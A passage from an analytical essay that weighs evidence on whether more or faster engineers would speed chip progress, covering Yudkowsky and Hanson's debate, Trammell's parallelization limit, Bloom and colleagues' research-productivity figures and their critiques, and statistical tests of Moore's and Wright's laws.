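Hanson used the familiar case of Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, but it never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had made the team only slightly faster, too little to keep the cycle of improvement going. Both explanations fit, so the case is weak evidence about engineers whose own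 thinking speeds up.

One of the two forecasting rules at issue here is the outside view, which means predicting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. It works well for everyday plans. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall last year's date than if they picture each step. Applied to chips, the outside view means extending the measured trend.

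The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, supports the opposite approach. While the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a forecast about a change of policy has to rest on the causes behind a pattern, since the pattern may not survive the change. By this argument, Moore's law may not hold for faster engineers, because it was observed when engineers thought at human speed.

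Yudkowsky also complains that people who use the outside view cannot agree on which cases are similar. Kurzweil compared the arrival of machine intelligence to the past course of Moore's law, while Hanson compared it to the beginnings of farming and industry, and they reached very different forecasts.

Which rule is better depends on how far the imagined case is from experience. Yudkowsky asks whether minds running a million times faster than ours, which would fit a year of thinking into 31 seconds, would still need 18 months for the next generation of hardware. No past case resembles that, so the trend line is a poor guide. Doubling the research staff is much more familiar, since the industry's 18-fold rise in research effort amounts to about four doublings. Those doublings were gradual, however, so the record is less informative about a sudden one.

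### More engineers or faster ones

The gain from doubling the number of engineers depends on λ. Doubling the speed of the engineers and everything they work with doubles the growth rate whatever the value of λ, because the same history runs at twice the speed. With λ at 0.5, engineers who work twice as fast cut a two-year doubling time to one year, compared with 1.4 years for twice as many engineers.

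If λ is 0 because each discovery has to wait for the one before it, adding staff does not speed up progress, but staff who work twice as fast still halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky's claim that progress is a function of the engineers could therefore be true even if hiring more of them made no difference.

Yudkowsky believes that hiring helps rather little because of what he calls serial causal depth, the number of steps that have to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because the jet plane built on the earlier engine. Parallel computing has the same limit. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems, including physical simulations, consist of steps that each need the result of the last, so adding parallel processors cannot efficiently speed them up.

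As evidence, Yudkowsky points out that Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on R&D, so doubling the staff would have been hard but possible. Yudkowsky infers that Intel expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on others it has not yet made.

This inference is weak, because doubling the staff could double the speed of progress and still lose money. Suppose λ is 1 and doubling the staff brings a new generation every year instead of every two. R&D would rise from 17% to 34% of current sales. Intel would also have to re-equip its factories twice as often, and each generation would have half as long to earn back its cost before the next replaced it. Unless faster progress brought in much more revenue, Intel would do better to keep its staff as it was. We can infer from Intel's choice how much it values speed,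 but not what more engineers could achieve. Yudkowsky also suggests that Intel may have simply set its research budget to keep up with the pace the industry expected.

Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel may also wait because it expects to build on discoveries made elsewhere. Intel buys its printing machines from ASML, for example, and doubling Intel's engineers would not make the next machine arrive sooner. If ASML and the other suppliers doubled their staff too, Intel would not have to wait as long. The return to extra effort could therefore be low for one firm and much higher for the whole industry.

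Waiting for experiments is harder to avoid. Yudkowsky accepts that faster thinking would do little for astronomers, who already use every available minute of telescope time. He argues that most laboratories close at night, so they must be limited by their researchers' brains rather than their equipment. By that test, research on chip manufacturing looks more like astronomy, because chip factories run day and night. A test wafer also takes weeks or months to pass through a factory. Chip designers wait less because they do much of their work in simulation.

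Suppose a two-year generation consists of one year of work that engineers can divide among themselves and one year of waiting for test wafers. Doubling the staff shortens the first part to six months, so the generation takes 18 months, for a λ of about 0.4. Doubling it again saves only another three months, for a λ of about 0.26. No number of engineers could bring the total below a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) credits a more general version of this point to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing research population divides up the easily divided tasks first, he argues, so each further addition has less to work on.

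### Trammell's limit on useful effort

Trammell (2026) models this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Duplicated research adds almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

The standard equation sets no upper limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, it implies that about 11 billion times as many engineers would double chip performance in ten minutes instead of two years. Trammell finds this implausible. Somebody still has to identify each improvement, carry it out and test it, usually over several rounds.

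In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the actual effort and the amount that current tools can divide and coordinate. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. Examples include accurate simulators, which let many people test ideas at once without waiting for the real production line, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

Suppose current tools can keep only 15,000 chip researchers usefully busy, and an industry with λ = 1 doubles its staff from 10,000 to 20,000. Its growth rate rises from 35% to about 53%, because the last 5,000 researchers add nothing until the tools improve. The doubling time falls to 1.3 years, instead of the one year it would reach if all 20,000 could work productively.

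Trammell applies the model to AI systems that take over AI research and so multiply the number of researchers very quickly. There are three cases:

- **The tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows.** The limit never matters, and the standard models remain correct.
- **The tools improve faster than the technology itself but more slowly than research effort.** Progress still accelerates without end, but less quickly than the standard models predict.
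- **The tools improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth.** Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks the supply of researchers has usually limited progress more than their tools have. If so, the tools might well support twice today's chip workforce, and the past record would be a reasonable guide to the effect of that doubling, though a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase in researchers.

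AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their results directly. Solomonoff made a related point in an afterthought to the 1985 paper. The parts of one large machine can exchange ideas in full detail, while human scientists have to put theirs into words, so a machine several times larger might be worth much more than several separate scientists. Trammell also sees a drawback in that copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

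Nobody has measured this limit, and Trammell proposes an experiment to find it. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. They would measure each group's progress over a fixed period and note the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Then they would improve the coordination tools and see how much that size changes.

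Each group would start from the same place, so the experiment could separate the effect of group size from the effect of rising difficulty. The results would apply more directly to chip design than to manufacturing, because agents working on NanoGPT don't have to wait for wafers to be made.

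## Growth accounting: 18 times the researchers for the same doubling

Since the 1950s, economists have used growth accounting to work out from historical data how much of a country's growth comes from extra workers and machines and how much from better technology. Bloom and colleagues applied it to research, calculating how research productivity had changed over time. They circulated the work in 2017, and the American Economic Review published it in 2020 with the same headline figure for chips.

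"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests the theory that research productivity is constant within each product and only seems to fall because the economy keeps adding products. National statistics mix all products together, so they can't be used to test this. Researchers can test it on a single product with good records, and the records for chips are among the best.

### Where the 18-fold figure comes from

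Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of transistors on a computer's main processor, which doubled about every two years from 1971. They assumed constant growth of 35% a year instead of measuring each year separately. If growth had in fact slowed by the end, research productivity would have fallen further than they calculated.

To measure research effort, they added up the R&D spending of 11 chip equipment makers and 30 chip firms from around the world, including Intel, Fairchild, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree.

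They had a theoretical reason for dividing by wages. In some models with constant research productivity, a country spends a fixed share of its income on research. Spending then rises as the country gets richer, so progress per dollar falls even though a fixed number of researchers can keep growth steady forever. Wages also rise with national income, so dividing spending by wages removes this false decline.

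The number of effective researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Because the growth rate of transistor counts is assumed to be constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, halving about every ten years.

If research productivity had stayed constant, the doubling time would have fallen to about six weeks by 2014. Research effort averaged nearly six times its 1971 level over the whole period, so the industry would have completed about 128 doublings instead of the actual 22 or so.

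### Other ways of counting the researchers

Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of a chip company's R&D is related to fitting more transistors on a chip. In their narrow count, if half of a firm's recent patents are in the class for semiconductor devices, they include half of its R&D. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

Their broad count includes everything specialist chip firms spend, and uses patents only to identify the chip research of conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. Some versions also halve the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms that mostly make memory or chips for cars and televisions, because even their semiconductor patents may have little to do with Moore's law.

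The table gives β (the yearly growth in effort divided by 35%) and r for each count. The last two columns show the projected effect of one lasting doubling of research effort if λ is 1 and effort otherwise keeps growing at its historical rate.

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in effort per year | β | Extra doublings after ten years | Extra doublings eventually (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
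| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 0.14 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 0.16 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 0.19 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 0.22 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The bottom two rows are poor guides to the industry. Intel was three years old in 1971 and accounted for 0.4% of the R&D in the sample. Its 347-fold rise mostly reflects a start-up growing into the largest company in its field. Intel also built on other firms' research throughout, which a count of its own staff leaves out. Without those rows, r ranges from about 4.6 to 7.3.

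The choice of count makes little difference over a decade. An industry that doubled its staff would be 3.4 doublings ahead after ten years by the narrow count and 2.8 by the broad one. The choice mainly affects the estimate of how long the benefit lasts.

### Why chips look so much better than corn

Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation for crops, listed companies and the whole US economy. Chips have the lowest β of the cases in which progress became harder, at 0.2. The next lowest is 0.9, for companies whose progress they measured by stock market value. The β for the whole economy is 3.4, and for corn it is 4.5 or 7.2, depending on which research they included. One version of the cotton figures gives a negative β, meaning that cotton research became more productive.

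β is lower for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though research productivity fell faster in chips (6.8% a year against 5.3%), because β measures the fall for a given amount of progress. Transistor counts grew 35% a year, while the economy's overall productivity grew only about 1.5%. Each doubling of transistor counts lowers research productivity in chips by about 13%, whereas a doubling of the economy's productivity would lower research productivity across the economy by about 90%.

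With a β of 3.4, a lasting doubling of research across the economy would eventually raise the economy's productivity by 23%. The same doubling in corn research would raise yields by 10% to 17%, and in chip research it would multiply the transistor count more than thirtyfold.

Bloom and colleagues argue that firms invested so heavily in chip research, even as its productivity fell quickly, because demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile. Demand grew this fast because chips go into almost everything. With research growing so rapidly, the industry then moved quickly on to harder problems.

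However, part of the contrast with corn comes from the units. Suppose the industry had tracked the width of its transistors instead of their number. Halving the width in both directions fits four times as many into the same area, so one halving of width equals two doublings of the count. The same progress would then have been measured as width shrinking 17.5% a year, with a β of 0.4 and an r of 2.5.

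Doubling transistors is not the same achievement as doubling corn yields, so it is hard to say how much higher the returns to research are for chips than for corn. This is not a problem within the chip industry, as long as r and the doubling time refer to the same measure.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Since the growth of transistor counts is fixed at 35%, the research productivity series is the inverse of the spending series. It would show the same 18-fold fall if the calendar-time hypothesis were true and the extra researchers had achieved nothing, so it is not evidence against that hypothesis.

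Bloom and colleagues assume that effort causes progress. They do not test whether it does, or whether firms raised their spending to stay on a schedule they had already accepted. They also set λ to 1 without estimating it.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a related complaint in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, which is that the equation always fits the data perfectly because β can take a different value for each industry and period. The 0.2 for chips summarises one period, and nobody has tested whether it predicts another.

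Progress could also have come to require more research effort for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, and Bloom and colleagues mention two. Established firms may have moved towards defensive research, which protects their market position without improving the product much. Cuts to publicly funded basic research may also have left industry with less to build on.

If such causes accounted for half the fall in research productivity, β would be about 0.1 and r about 10. Progress would use up the easy problems more slowly than the raw figures suggest, so a boost from extra staff would last longer. Likewise, if effective research effort grew less than 18-fold, and effort does drive progress, doubling the staff would help more than the baseline implies.

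### Percentages or transistors

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raise the most basic objection, that what counts as progress depends on what one assumes an idea does. If an engineer finds a way to build each transistor from 10% fewer components, a chip of the same size can hold 11% more transistors, however many it held before. A thinner alloy on one side of the transistor might instead add a fixed number of transistors, and an alloy that leaks a little current might help less and less as chips get more crowded.

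By their calculation, chips were gaining about 1.16 million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. With 18 times as many researchers, that is about 64,000 times as many added transistors per researcher. (Growth of exactly 35% a year throughout would give about 190,000.) So research productivity rose about 64,000-fold when measured in transistors added, but fell 18-fold when measured in percentage growth.

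Both figures are consistent with a β of about 0.2. Bloom and colleagues accept that their unit is a convenient definition and say a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Percentages are the right unit for doubling times. If engineers added a million transistors a year, the count would double in one year on a chip with a million transistors, but would take a thousand years to double on a chip with a billion. An engineer in 2014 added far more transistors than an engineer in 1971 but contributed much less towards the next doubling.

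The objection applies more strongly to the other case studies. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady amount each year rather than a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to fit the trend makes measured output roughly flat every time. The result then depends only on the number of researchers, not on the actual pace of progress. They also note that crop yields and US productivity grew roughly linearly, and that chips are the only case in the study with exponential growth. The percentage unit therefore suits chips better than any of the other cases.

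They also point out that falling research productivity within one technology does not show that it is falling for computing as a whole, because some researchers are working on whatever comes next. An economist studying computing a century ago would have looked at mechanical gears, relays or vacuum tubes, and could not have known that the transistor would replace them all. This limits what we can infer from β about the distant future. It is less of a worry for 1971 to 2014, when the transistor was dominant throughout.

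### Researchers who were working on something else

Much of what chip firms call R&D goes to designing new products. According to a post on the blog Nintil, Intel spends by far the most on R&D, followed by the equipment makers combined, then Qualcomm, Analog Devices, Broadcom and TSMC. The post raises the question of whether Broadcom or Analog Devices ever made a chip that appeared on a Moore's law chart. If they did not, their engineers should hardly count toward the research effort behind Moore's law.

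The theory of ever more products could also apply within a single industry. If most of the new researchers went to work on phone chips and sensors, the number working on denser processors might have grown slowly, and their productivity might not have fallen. The narrow count partly addresses this objection, because it excludes most of Intel's recent R&D and still rises 8-fold. That would be enough to cut the doubling time to three months if productivity were constant.

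The narrow count assumes that a semiconductor patent takes as much research as any other patent. Developing a manufacturing process is expensive and firms keep many of the results secret, so the count may remove too much research. But the patent class also covers solar cells, sensors and other devices unrelated to processors, so it may remove too little.

Guzey and colleagues tried to see how far such corrections could go. They started from the 18-fold rise and made four assumptions:

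1. **Only semiconductor research counts.** This is the narrow count, which reduces 18 to 8.
2. **Half of the remaining research is on other devices.** As uses for semiconductors multiplied, a smaller share of the patents concerned processors. This reduces 8 to 4.
3. **The typical researcher produces a quarter as many ideas.** They suppose that the most talented people went into software, so the typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th. This reduces 4 to 1.
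4. **Ageing firms make researchers half as productive.** Bureaucracy makes it harder to get an idea into production. This reduces 1 to a half.

Guzey and colleagues offer this exercise to show how sensitive the 18-fold figure is. They do not believe its implication that progress in chips became twice as easy between 1971 and 2014, and they call it extremely unlikely that the research needed for a doubling stayed constant.

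The first assumption comes from the original study. The second is reasonable in direction, but its factor of two is a guess. With only these two assumptions, effort would have grown 3.2% a year and r would be about 11.

The third has the largest effect on the result and the weakest support. It relies on a long-running study of mathematically gifted young Americans, in which the top group was about six times as likely to obtain a patent as a group slightly less than one percentile below. Guzey and colleagues treat that figure as a ratio of ideas per person and reduce it to four for a fall of half a percentile. They assume the size of the fall and have no data on chip engineers to support it.

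The fourth is really an explanation of why research productivity fell, but it matters for the effect of extra staff. Bureaucracy does not get worse just because chips have improved, so if ageing firms are to blame, hiring more researchers would not bring on the next slowdown any sooner. New firms might also escape the problem.

If all four assumptions were right, doubling the research staff would permanently cut the doubling time by at least half. Even the most aggressive challenge to the 18-fold figure therefore moves the evidence away from diminishing productivity and towards the constant-productivity hypothesis, but doesn't support the view that research effort is irrelevant.

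### Research missing from the count

If the early figures missed some research that later figures include, the apparent growth in effort would be too large. Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent this by including firms that were important in 1971 and have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, but they accept that some bias could remain.

For research productivity to have stayed constant, the figures would need to have missed about 94% of chip research in 1971 and none in 2014. A smaller error would still affect r. If they missed only half of the research in 1971, effort actually rose 9-fold and r is close to 7.

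Research outside the industry biases the measure in the opposite direction. A discovery in materials science may lead to a better chip, but the count of chip researchers excludes the people who made the discovery. Bloom and colleagues argue that such outside help makes the industry's own researchers look more productive, so it cannot explain a decline in their productivity. This is right as long as outside help did not shrink.

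But if outside help grew faster than the industry's own research, total effort rose more than 18-fold and the real r is lower. A 36-fold rise, for example, would lower r to about 4.2. This is one of the few corrections that would reduce the long-run value of extra researchers.

### Less able researchers

A growing profession may have to take weaker recruits. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of American researchers fell 49% between 1960 and 2017, while researchers' share of the workforce tripled.

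The estimate uses pay as a proxy for research ability, which nobody measures directly on that scale. People who left research for other graduate jobs earned less than the researchers who stayed. This suggests that researchers on the edge of the profession are weaker than average, and that expanding it brings in more people like them. The survey of graduates starts only in the 1990s, so the estimate for earlier decades depends on a model of how ability is distributed across the population.

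Dividing spending by wages already allows for some of this, but how much depends on whose wages are used. Suppose all graduates become half as able and earn half as much, while each firm employs the same number of researchers. R&D spending on salaries and the average graduate wage both halve, so the measured number of effective researchers stays the same even though their real capacity has halved.

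According to Ekerdt and Wu, this is roughly what happened. The decline came mainly from the expansion of college education, which lowered the average ability of graduates. But research took a shrinking share of graduates, which slightly raised the average ability of researchers.

Bloom and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated their calculations with national income per person in place of graduate wages. The results were similar, so the falling quality of graduates probably explains only a modest part of the 18-fold figure. Even if the full 49% applied to chip researchers between 1971 and 2014, and the original measure had allowed for none of it, effort would still have risen about 9-fold, and r would be nearly 7.

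Ekerdt and Wu describe the decline in average researcher ability as transitional, since it stops once research stops taking a larger share of the workforce. The effect of harder problems, by contrast, is permanent. When they separate the two effects for the US economy, the long-run growth rate that standard models predict rises by a factor of 1.85. If the same is true of chips, part of the past fall in research productivity will not continue.

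### Patents as a measure of ideas

Fort and colleagues question whether slow growth is evidence of scarce ideas. An invention raises output only if a firm develops it, sells it and wins customers from less efficient rivals. If regulation or weak competition hinders this, growth per researcher will fall even if researchers are as inventive as ever.

To separate the two steps, they matched US patents to census records for every American employer from 1977 to 2021. They found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. So did breakthrough patents, those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth held steady or strengthened. But growth weakened in the part that firms' own patents and hiring did not explain.

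*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk essay about an earlier version of the work, reports that patents per R&D dollar have risen 50% since 1977 and breakthrough patents threefold. It compares the problem to farmers not buying better seeds. Crop yields would stall and research would look unproductive, even though the plant breeders had done their job.

This is a serious challenge to conclusions about the whole economy, but it is weaker for chips. A transistor count is a physical property of a product, so it does not depend on how well markets turn inventions into national income. Something like the seed problem could arise if engineers developed denser chips that nobody wanted to pay for. This was rarely an issue between 1971 and 2014, because denser chips were also cheaper per transistor for most of that time.

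The patent results also come largely from other industries. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% to 12% over the period, as firms in information and professional services replaced them. Among publicly traded companies, the kind that supplied most of the chip data, ordinary patents per R&D dollar fell, though breakthrough patents rose. A firm can also produce more patents per researcher while each patent contributes less to the next doubling.

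Growth accounting requires an assumed value for λ, and a result from Fort and colleagues bears on it. They compared each firm with itself over time and found that a firm that doubled its R&D obtained about 20% more patents in the late 1970s and about 39% more by the 2010s. If patents tracked technical progress, and if the same relationship held for whole industries, λ would be between about 0.3 and 0.5.

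Neither condition holds very well. The comparison covers all industries and does not prove that the extra spending caused the extra patents. A single firm that doubles its research may also win patents that its rivals would otherwise have won, which would make the effect look larger than it is for the industry. Or its discoveries may help those rivals, making the effect on the industry larger than the firm's own patents suggest.

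## Statistical tests over time: calendar, production or research

Growth accounting assumes that research effort drives progress. That assumption is hard to test statistically because research effort, total chip production and chip performance all grew roughly exponentially over time. The date, production and research effort therefore each predict chip performance about equally well.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

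In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran US aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building an aircraft falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this relationship an experience curve, or Wright's law:

y = C · x^(−w)

Here y is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative production (all the units ever made), and C and w are constants. Moore's law in its general form has cost falling by a fixed percentage each year:

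y = B · e^(−mt)

In this form progress depends only on the date t, as in the calendar-time hypothesis.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested these and several other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium, solar panels and beer. Each had between 10 and 39 years of data on cost and production. The researchers picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data before it, forecast the cost in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for other starting years, which produced 37,745 forecast errors.

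Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, but only narrowly. For all five formulas in the final comparison, a typical forecast ten years ahead missed the true cost by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. Errors grew slightly faster over time for Moore's law than for Wright's law, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

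The test also favored Wright's law, which predicts cost from cumulative production, by supplying the production that factories actually reached. Someone in 1985 forecasting the 1995 price of memory would have had to guess how many chips the world would make by then.

A sixth formula, from the economist William Nordhaus, used both the date and cumulative production. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. When two causes rise together, a formula can attribute nearly all the progress to either one and still fit the past, but its forecasts go wrong if the two later diverge even a little.

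Later work also found little difference in accuracy between Moore's law and Wright's law. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated Moore's law as a steady trend with random yearly shocks that accumulate. On 53 technologies, this model predicted both costs and the size of the forecast errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than Moore's. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

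The date therefore forecasts well while existing trends continue. This only weakly supports the calendar-time hypothesis, which also predicts what happens when effort changes. A clear win for Wright's law would not have shown whether research drives progress either. If chips improved only through making them, doubling the research staff would achieve nothing unless factories also made more chips. But Nagy and colleagues suggest treating cumulative production as a proxy for all the effort invested in a technology, including research.

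### Sahal's result

Nagy and colleagues credit the explanation for the near-tie to an earlier writer, Sahal. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = X₀ · e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

y = C · X₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

If cost follows an experience curve with exponent w and production grows at a constant rate g, cost falls at a constant rate m = w · g, which is Moore's law. The argument also works in reverse. If cost falls at rate m for any reason, and production happens to grow at rate g, a plot of cost against cumulative production will show an experience curve with w = m/g.

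For example, suppose production doubles every two years and each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 30%. After two years a chip costs 70% of its original price, and after four years 49%, so its cost halves in about 3.9 years. (In the formula, w is 0.515 and g is 0.347 a year, which makes m about 0.178.) One forecaster could attribute the fall in cost to the passage of time and another to growing production, and no data from this industry would show which was right.

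The calendar and experience-curve forecasts would differ if yearly production stopped growing. Cost would keep halving every 3.9 years under the calendar model. Under the experience curve, the next halving would take about 8 years and the one after that about 32, because cumulative production takes longer to double each time when yearly output is constant.

Few technologies have allowed that test. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. They also calculated m/g for each technology, and it agreed closely with the w they had fitted directly.

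Research effort has the same problem. When λ is 1, the law of motion for technology is an experience curve, with researcher-years in place of chips. If r is 5, each doubling of cumulative researcher-years brings five doublings of chip performance. Cumulative researcher-years have also grown roughly exponentially, so by Sahal's result this curve also implies a steady trend over time.

### When lower costs cause higher production

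A plot of cost against production can also mislead because cheaper products sell more. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, explain this with another model by Nordhaus. Let a be the yearly fall in cost from causes unrelated to production, and b the true effect of experience. Demand grows at a rate d for other reasons, and each 1% fall in price raises sales by ε%. The experience curve that an analyst measures is then

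w = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

This equals b only if a is 0. Suppose experience has no effect, so b is 0, and cost falls 10% a year whatever anyone does. If demand grows 10% a year and ε is 1, production grows 20% a year. The analyst finds a w of 0.5 and concludes that each doubling of production cuts cost by 29%, when the true figure is zero. This is an obvious concern for chips, because falling prices opened up so many new uses for them.

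Adding the date to the calculation should help in principle, but in practice it makes the estimates unstable, as it did in the forecasting test. In one study of energy technologies that Lafond and colleagues cite, a time trend also tended to absorb the effect of R&D, while leaving the estimated effect of experience roughly unchanged. An improvement that seems to come with the passage of time may therefore come from research that the analyst measured badly or left out.

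### Factories in the Second World War

Lafond and colleagues looked for a period when production did not follow a smooth exponential and did not depend much on price, and found one in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, and their orders rose steeply and later fell. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for instance, began in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even as output shrank.

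They compiled monthly records of labour per unit for 152 series covering aircraft, ships and vehicles, early and late costs for 523 military products, and contract prices for branches of the War Department. They estimated how much of each fall in cost was associated with experience (cumulative production of that item) and how much with time alone. The table gives the results with both variables in the equation.

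| Data | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | Fall in cost per month from time alone | Share of total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices, 7 branches | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. The contract prices are the weakest evidence, because neither effect is statistically significant there and the effect of experience disappears if each branch has its own time trend. The labour figures are the strongest evidence. Labour per unit fell 6.6% a month, and experience accounts for about 4.4 percentage points of that. One exception to the pattern is Boeing's B-17 plant in Seattle, where an earlier study found that productivity stopped rising when the plant cut production.

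These results count against a strict calendar view of manufacturing costs, since a surge in orders does seem to have brought costs down sooner. They are much weaker evidence about research. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly R&D figures for individual products, and government research grew very fast during the war, so its effects could appear in either the production estimate or the time estimate. The time estimate covers any change in cost that did not depend on how many units of that product factories had made, so it would include savings from research, such as a new welding method from a government laboratory.

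The factories also mostly mass-produced fixed designs. Progress in chips depends on replacing the design and the process every few years, so the wartime evidence is more relevant to what happens within one generation of chips than to the arrival of the next.

### Learning in memory chips

For chips, the classic figure was a 28% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced it to a 1983 government report, which cited a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The Commerce Department took its data from a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter. The data were yearly average prices and total output from 1964 to 1975, and the estimate took nothing else into account. Nordhaus's model shows why this kind of correlation can mislead.

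Irwin and Klenow used much finer data: quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 by every firm that sold DRAM on the open market, covering seven generations of chip. These records are more informative than an industry total because, at any given time, some firms had made far more of a given chip than others. Costs fell about 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative production. A firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

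Most of this learning shows up in the yield, the share of chips that work. Early in a generation, as many as 90% of the chips could be defective, and with experience that figure could fall below 10%. Because yield can't exceed 100%, a generation that starts with one working chip in ten can become at most ten times cheaper this way, a little over three halvings of cost. Further progress then requires a new generation.

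Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chip carried over to the next in only two of the seven generations, and the effect was marginal in both. Production experience can therefore explain why a memory chip gets cheaper after its launch, but it does not explain well why chips kept getting denser for half a century. Research is the obvious alternative explanation, but the study did not measure research effort, so it cannot show how much sooner more research would have produced the next generation.

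Even the learning within a generation may come from research. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that learning curves in chip factories came from deliberate work to raise yields, not automatically from higher volume. Lafond and colleagues cite a similar finding from the chemical industry, where cost followed production most closely for products that had their own R&D projects. If so, a chipmaker with twice as many engineers could bring a new process up to a good yield sooner, without making more chips first. But the engineers would still need some production to learn from, because they need actual wafers to trace defects.

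### Putting research effort into the equation

To estimate λ directly, economists need a measure of research effort alongside the measure of progress. Taking logarithms of the law of motion turns it into a sum:

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β · ln A + λ · ln S

In principle, an ordinary regression can then estimate β and λ from the yearly data, but not with the chip series that Bloom and colleagues used, because they set growth at 35% every year. With the left-hand side constant, a regression would estimate both β and λ as 0, and the result would favor the calendar-time hypothesis only because of how they built the data.

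Erdil and colleagues compare regression with three other methods. The simplest divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of effort, which gives only r. Maximum likelihood adds random shocks to the law of motion and finds the values of β and λ that make the observed history most probable. When there is very little data, Bayesian methods start from a wide range of plausible values and narrow it using the available observations.

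Erdil and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for any measure of research effort. An analyst fits the model once with λ free and once with λ fixed at 0, so that effort has no influence. If the first version does not fit significantly better, the data provide no evidence that effort, measured this way, affects progress. They warn that measures of effort often fail this test in practice.

The US economy is one such failure. Using Bloom and colleagues' figures for 1948 to 2014, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. If research had no effect, chance would produce an improvement in fit this large about 13% of the time, too often to rule chance out. They conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that measured research influences productivity, and that a similar criticism applies to Bloom and colleagues' other cases. They did not run the test on chips.

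Research and productivity are almost perfectly correlated, so the test has very little power, and a failed test isn't evidence that λ is 0. The 95% range for the US estimate runs from about −0.3 to 2.9, so the data are as compatible with a λ of 1 or 2 as with 0.

Poor measurement can also make λ look too small. Suppose an analyst measures research effort by counting patent applications, and a change in the law doubles applications while laboratories carry on as before. Measured effort doubles but the rate of progress stays the same, so the analyst concludes that effort hardly matters. The same would happen with chips if a firm relabelled its product testing as R&D.

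Data on Stockfish, a free chess program, passed the statistical test. Its developers try out each proposed change by having versions of the program play each other. Erdil and colleagues measured progress by how much less computing power the program needed to reach a given playing strength, and effort by the number of these tests completed per day. Testing rose and fell instead of growing smoothly, which made the two exponents much easier to estimate separately. The researchers estimate λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so doubling the testing would speed up progress by about 31%. An improvement in fit this large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

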